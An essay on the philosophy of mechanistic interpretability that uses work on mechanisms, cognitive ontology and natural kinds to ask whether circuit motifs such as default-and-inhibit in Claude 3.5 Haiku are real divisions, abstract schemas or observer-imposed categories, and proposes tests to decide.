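The "new mechanists" are philosophers who argue that many sciences explain things by describing mechanisms. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the entities include chemical messengers and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. In an attribution graph, the prompt is the starting condition, the features are the entities, their effects on one another are the activities, and the output is the finishing condition.

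According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon, and that phenomenon determines its boundaries. A part belongs to the mechanism if it is relevant to the phenomenon.

A researcher who traces an arbitrary prompt therefore doesn't need to choose a task, such as naming capitals, but still has to choose what to explain, usually the probability of one token at one position. The two graphs of the carrot couplet differ because one explains "rabbit" and the other explains "like" in the same line.

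Even a researcher explaining a single token has to choose what to explain, because the token's probability depends on how its score compares with those of other tokens. Suppose the Texas features add 2.4 to the score of "Austin" and nothing to that of "Sacramento", while the "say a capital" features add 1.5 to both. Both groups help explain the score of "Austin", but only the Texas features help explain why "Austin" beats "Sacramento", because the 1.5 cancels out. Whether the "say a capital" features are part of the mechanism therefore depends on which of these the researcher wants to explain, even though the model is the same.

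Machamer and colleagues also require continuity, meaning that each stage must produce the next. They call a description with gaps a mechanism sketch. By this standard, many attribution graphs are sketches, because error nodes and frozen attention leave gaps.

A mechanism schema, by contrast, is an abstract description of a type of mechanism that researchers can fill in with known parts. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema, and so is "city → state → capital". Machamer and colleagues distinguish how abstract a schema is from how many cases it covers. The schema for some viruses, "RNA → protein", is just as abstract as the one for DNA but covers far fewer organisms. In the same way, "subject → bridge entity → answer" sounds more general than "city → state → capital", but readers can't tell from the name whether the model uses the schema for anything except capitals.

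### How neuroscience sorted the mind

Neuroscientists have already tried to match human categories to the parts of a complicated network, the brain. Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, explains that the standard approach treats categories such as memory and attention as real kinds that explain behaviour and exist in neural activity. Viola, in *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, traces the expectation of a one-to-one match between mental and neural parts to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

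Cognitive categories did not match brain mechanisms one to one. One category can involve several mechanisms. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, cite a study in which memorizing word lists and recalling childhood experiences activated partly different brain regions, although researchers use both to measure remembering. One region can also contribute to many tasks, which the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson calls neural reuse. A language model could likewise use several motifs for one task and the same motif in many tasks.

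The same brain region can serve different mental processes, so it is risky to infer a process from an active region. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined this practice, known as reverse inference, in 2006. If a region is active in 80% of memory tasks and 60% of other tasks, seeing it active multiplies the odds that a task involves memory by only 80/60, or about 1.33. Likewise, if the "known answer" features are often active on prompts where they suppress nothing, finding them in a graph is poor evidence of the default-and-inhibit motif.

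Francken and colleagues argue that researchers can't replace the old categories just by grouping tasks according to the mechanisms they engage. Their main example is response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, which is the closest human parallel to default-and-inhibit. In the stop signal task, a person presses a key on seeing a face unless a stop signal comes first. In the Simon task, something appears on the right but the person has to press a button on the left, so they must suppress the urge to respond on the right. Researchers use both tasks to measure response inhibition, but the Simon task may also involve choosing between responses.

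Researchers can compare the mechanisms behind two tasks to find out whether the tasks measure the same ability. But no two instances of a mechanism are physically identical, so someone has to decide which differences matter. Francken and colleagues call this the abstraction problem. For example, expectations help people recognize shapes in noisy images. One proposed mechanism suppresses signals that match the expectation, so that only unexpected signals pass on, and another strengthens the matching signals. The two mechanisms look the same in a broad description, because both use predictions to improve perception, but differ in a detailed one, because they have opposite effects on the same signals.

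Declining to answer raises the same problem. In some open models, refusing for safety and declining for lack of knowledge share a direction of internal activity. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, different features appear to drive the two kinds of refusal. A researcher will count one mechanism or two depending on whether they look only at the shared direction or also include the features that drive each refusal.

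Researchers also have to decide where a mechanism ends, which Francken and colleagues call the boundary problem. They ask whether an electromagnet's power source is part of the magnet or only a condition for it to work. The "Assistant" features in Haiku's default circuit are a similar case. The assistant context was the same for the questions about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan, so it is a background condition when explaining why those replies differed. But Haiku apologized about Batkin in the assistant context and guessed "pickleball" in plain text, so any explanation of that difference has to include the "Assistant" features.

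These decisions are circular, because researchers look to mechanisms to sort their tasks but need tasks to decide which mechanisms are alike and which parts belong to each. Francken and colleagues call this the "cycle of kinds". They don't consider it vicious, because the tasks that resolve a question about mechanisms can differ from the ones that raised it. For noisy images, a further experiment with new stimuli favoured the mechanism that strengthens expected signals. Researchers make progress by repeatedly adjusting tasks, categories and mechanisms to fit one another.

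In *How to build a cognitive ontology*, Francken (2025) proposes starting instead from the best systematic classification of behaviour. She reports that this yields finer categories that depend more on context. For language models, this would mean mapping when a model declines to answer across many kinds of question before looking for a circuit. The four published cases of the "can't answer" circuit are all about named people and were studied without most of this mapping.

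A researcher can rerun a prompt exactly on a language model and change any feature, which nobody can do with a human brain. This makes it easier to test a proposed grouping, but no easier to decide how detailed the grouping should be.

### Three views of what a motif is

#### Real divisions in the model

The realist view is that motifs exist in the model whether or not anyone describes them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives part of the argument for it. Neural networks are grown through training, not designed, so developers usually don't know how their networks perform a task. The paper therefore compares interpretability to the natural sciences, in which researchers discover structure that nobody designed.

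The best evidence that a category belongs to the model is that researchers can use it to predict and control the model's behavior on prompts that weren't used to define it. For example, swapping addition features changed the year in a journal citation from 1995 to 1998. People chose the labels for those features, but the labels can't explain why the year changed by exactly three.

Francken and colleagues describe the philosopher Richard Boyd's view that members of a kind should share both their behaviour and the mechanisms that explain it. Missing a real difference makes predictions worse, and adding a needless distinction complicates the classification without improving the predictions. To decide whether declining to name a sport and declining to name a paper are one motif or two, researchers can check whether separating them improves their predictions.

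A realist still has to account for human judgment about types and boundaries. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that people unavoidably rely partly on convention when they decide whether two mechanisms are of the same type and where one mechanism ends. He therefore doubts that mechanisms give a science a neutral way to choose its categories.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make a related objection to the search for a "One True Decomposition" of a network. They argue that there may be no single correct set of features. Researchers often assume there is one, and so treat feature splitting as a failure of their tools to find it. Biologists, by contrast, study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without deciding that only one of these levels is real, and which level matters most depends largely on what they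 want to know.

This is a strong argument that there is more than one correct set of categories, but a weak argument that the categories aren't real. Cells and organs are both real parts of an animal, even though neither is the only correct unit of study. A realist can accept several ways of dividing a model, as long as each one supports predictions that poorer divisions don't.

#### Abstract schemas

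A critic can accept that a motif describes the model correctly and still find it uninformative. "Find the intermediate fact, then use it" describes a database query or a person using an atlas as well as it describes Haiku. On this view, motifs are general patterns that fit many systems, so recognizing one tells us little about how the model works.

A schema can also produce the right result with the wrong parts. Machamer and colleagues describe an early proposal for how cells order the amino acids in a protein. George Gamow suggested in 1954 that amino acids fitted into holes along the DNA molecule. James Watson proposed that the holes were in RNA instead, where the neighbouring bases would determine their shapes. This explained the order and agreed with the available evidence. Researchers then found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, differed little between species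 whose DNA differed greatly, so it was unlikely to have the variety of holes needed to make such different proteins. A diagram of a motif could be plausible and wrong in the same way, so evidence about its parts matters as much as a correct output.

Levy and Bechtel defend schemas in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* (2013). They argue that explanations of how parts are connected often succeed by leaving out the details of the parts. Researchers can then use tools such as graph theory to explain how any mechanism with the same pattern of connections will behave. Their example is network motifs.

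Their defence works only where the pattern restricts the behaviour. The simulations of gene circuits showed that a feedforward loop with unknown signs restricts it very little. Default-and-inhibit restricts it more, because it specifies both a standing input and a negative connection. It therefore predicts that removing the suppressing features will bring back the response. The rival account, in which declining requires evidence of unfamiliarity, does not predict this.

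Philosophers call this kind of causation double prevention. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features would have prevented an answer, but the known-answer features stopped them from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biological mechanisms often work by inhibiting an inhibitor. The pattern is therefore not unique to language models, but the claim that this model uses it is still testable.

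#### The observer's vocabulary

On the observer view, people find the motifs they have words for. Humans, or language models trained on human text, label the steps in a graph, and their instructions can favour some concepts and exclude others. Annotators who had never heard of multi-hop reasoning might have divided the Dallas graph differently.

Williams and colleagues distinguish between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal component that carries the representation, such as a direction in the model's activity, and the content is what it represents, such as Texas. Researchers often use "feature" for both. Interventions show directly what a vehicle does inside the model, but a supernode's label is a claim about content and requires further evidence.

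Some features labeled "known answer" were active when Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. If they represent knowing the answer, they should not have been active. If they represent only a familiar subject, their activity was correct, since Karpathy is well known, and the fault lies in using familiarity to decide whether to answer. The graph is the same under both labels, but each suggests a different explanation of the hallucination and a different way to fix it.

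Researchers can measure how much depends on the labels by replacing each one with a number. They could still predict that suppressing group 3 will make group 7 more active, but not that group 3 will be active for an obscure author whose paper the model can recall, because that depends on what group 3 represents. The second kind of prediction tests the label separately from the circuit.

The grouping of features is harder to separate from the observer, because an annotator still chose which features to put together, even if the groups have numbers instead of names. Francken and colleagues accept what they call principled pluralism, in which scientists may divide the same system in several legitimate ways, but each division has to respect the system's causal structure.

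### Testing the views on default-and-inhibit

The three views lead to different predictions about new prompts. Suppose a user asks Haiku which river runs through an invented town and, for comparison, which river runs through Paris. Before tracing either prompt, researchers record which features made up the "can't answer" and known-answer groups on the Batkin and Jordan prompts, and what each intervention should do.

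| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real divisions | The same "can't answer" features make the model decline for the town, and activating the same known-answer features makes it name a river | Other features drive the reply, or the recorded features have little effect at the strengths they normally reach |
| Abstract schemas | Some features play the same roles, but the Batkin and Jordan graphs don't help to identify them or predict how strong their effects will be | The recorded features play the roles and correctly predict the size of each effect |
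| Observer's vocabulary | Annotators with different concepts group the features differently, and their groups predict the interventions equally well | Annotators who can't see the feature descriptions form similar groups, and these predict better than the alternatives |

The Paris prompt also tests the motif itself, and so would the easy question about the days of the week. If the "can't answer" features stay inactive when their suppressors are turned off, the default-and-inhibit schema is wrong for the Paris question, whichever view of motifs in general is right.

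Evidence from Gemma models is mixed. Ferrando and colleagues found entity features that worked for cities as well as people, which fits the realist view of the recognition step. But Che and Li found that these features had little effect at natural strengths.

The town prompt could also confirm the circuit without showing that it matters much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal called reverse regularity, which requires that when a phenomenon occurs, its mechanism was typically at work. Researchers could collect 100 questions that Haiku declines for lack of knowledge and check whether the circuit contributed to each refusal. If it contributed to 90 of them, it would be a good general explanation of why Haiku declines. If it contributed to only 15, it could still be a real part of the model, but most of the refusals would need another explanation.

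To test the observer view, researchers would need rival groupings of the same features. Suppose they use each grouping to predict the effects of 100 interventions on new prompts, with these average errors:

| Grouping | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original annotators | 0.20 |
| Annotators with a different set of concepts | 0.21 |
| Random groups of the same sizes | 0.50 |

The large gap between the first and last rows would show that some ways of grouping the features are better than others. The small gap between the first two would mean that there is no special reason to call the original grouping the correct one. Both a strict version of the observer view and the claim that there is only one true decomposition would fail this test. If random groups also had an error of about 0.20, the observer view would be much more plausible for this motif.

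### Useful to people and native to the model

These tests don't require a category to be free of human interests. People choose what to explain, but their choice doesn't determine what happens when they change a feature. The history of temperature, an example Francken and colleagues take from the philosopher Hasok Chang, shows that a category can start from human experience without being merely human. Scientists began with the feeling of hotness, then refined their concepts and measurements until neither depended on that feeling.

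A category can also be useful without matching a division within the model. "Questions about capitals" is a convenient heading for a test, even if the model answers some by lookup and others from memory. Conversely, routine features that copy a word or promote numbers may form stable groups that few people want to study.

Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it mirrors a unique structure. This makes usefulness part of the standard, but which decompositions are useful depends on the model. For example, a developer who wants Haiku to stop inventing papers needs features that influence whether it declines to answer.

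People with different goals may group the same prompts differently. That developer might put the questions about Batkin and Karpathy together, because the model lacks the answer to both. Someone studying how Haiku words its apologies might instead group the Batkin question with requests for dangerous instructions. Both groupings could be native to the model if the first predicts which interventions stop invented answers and the second predicts which ones change the apology.
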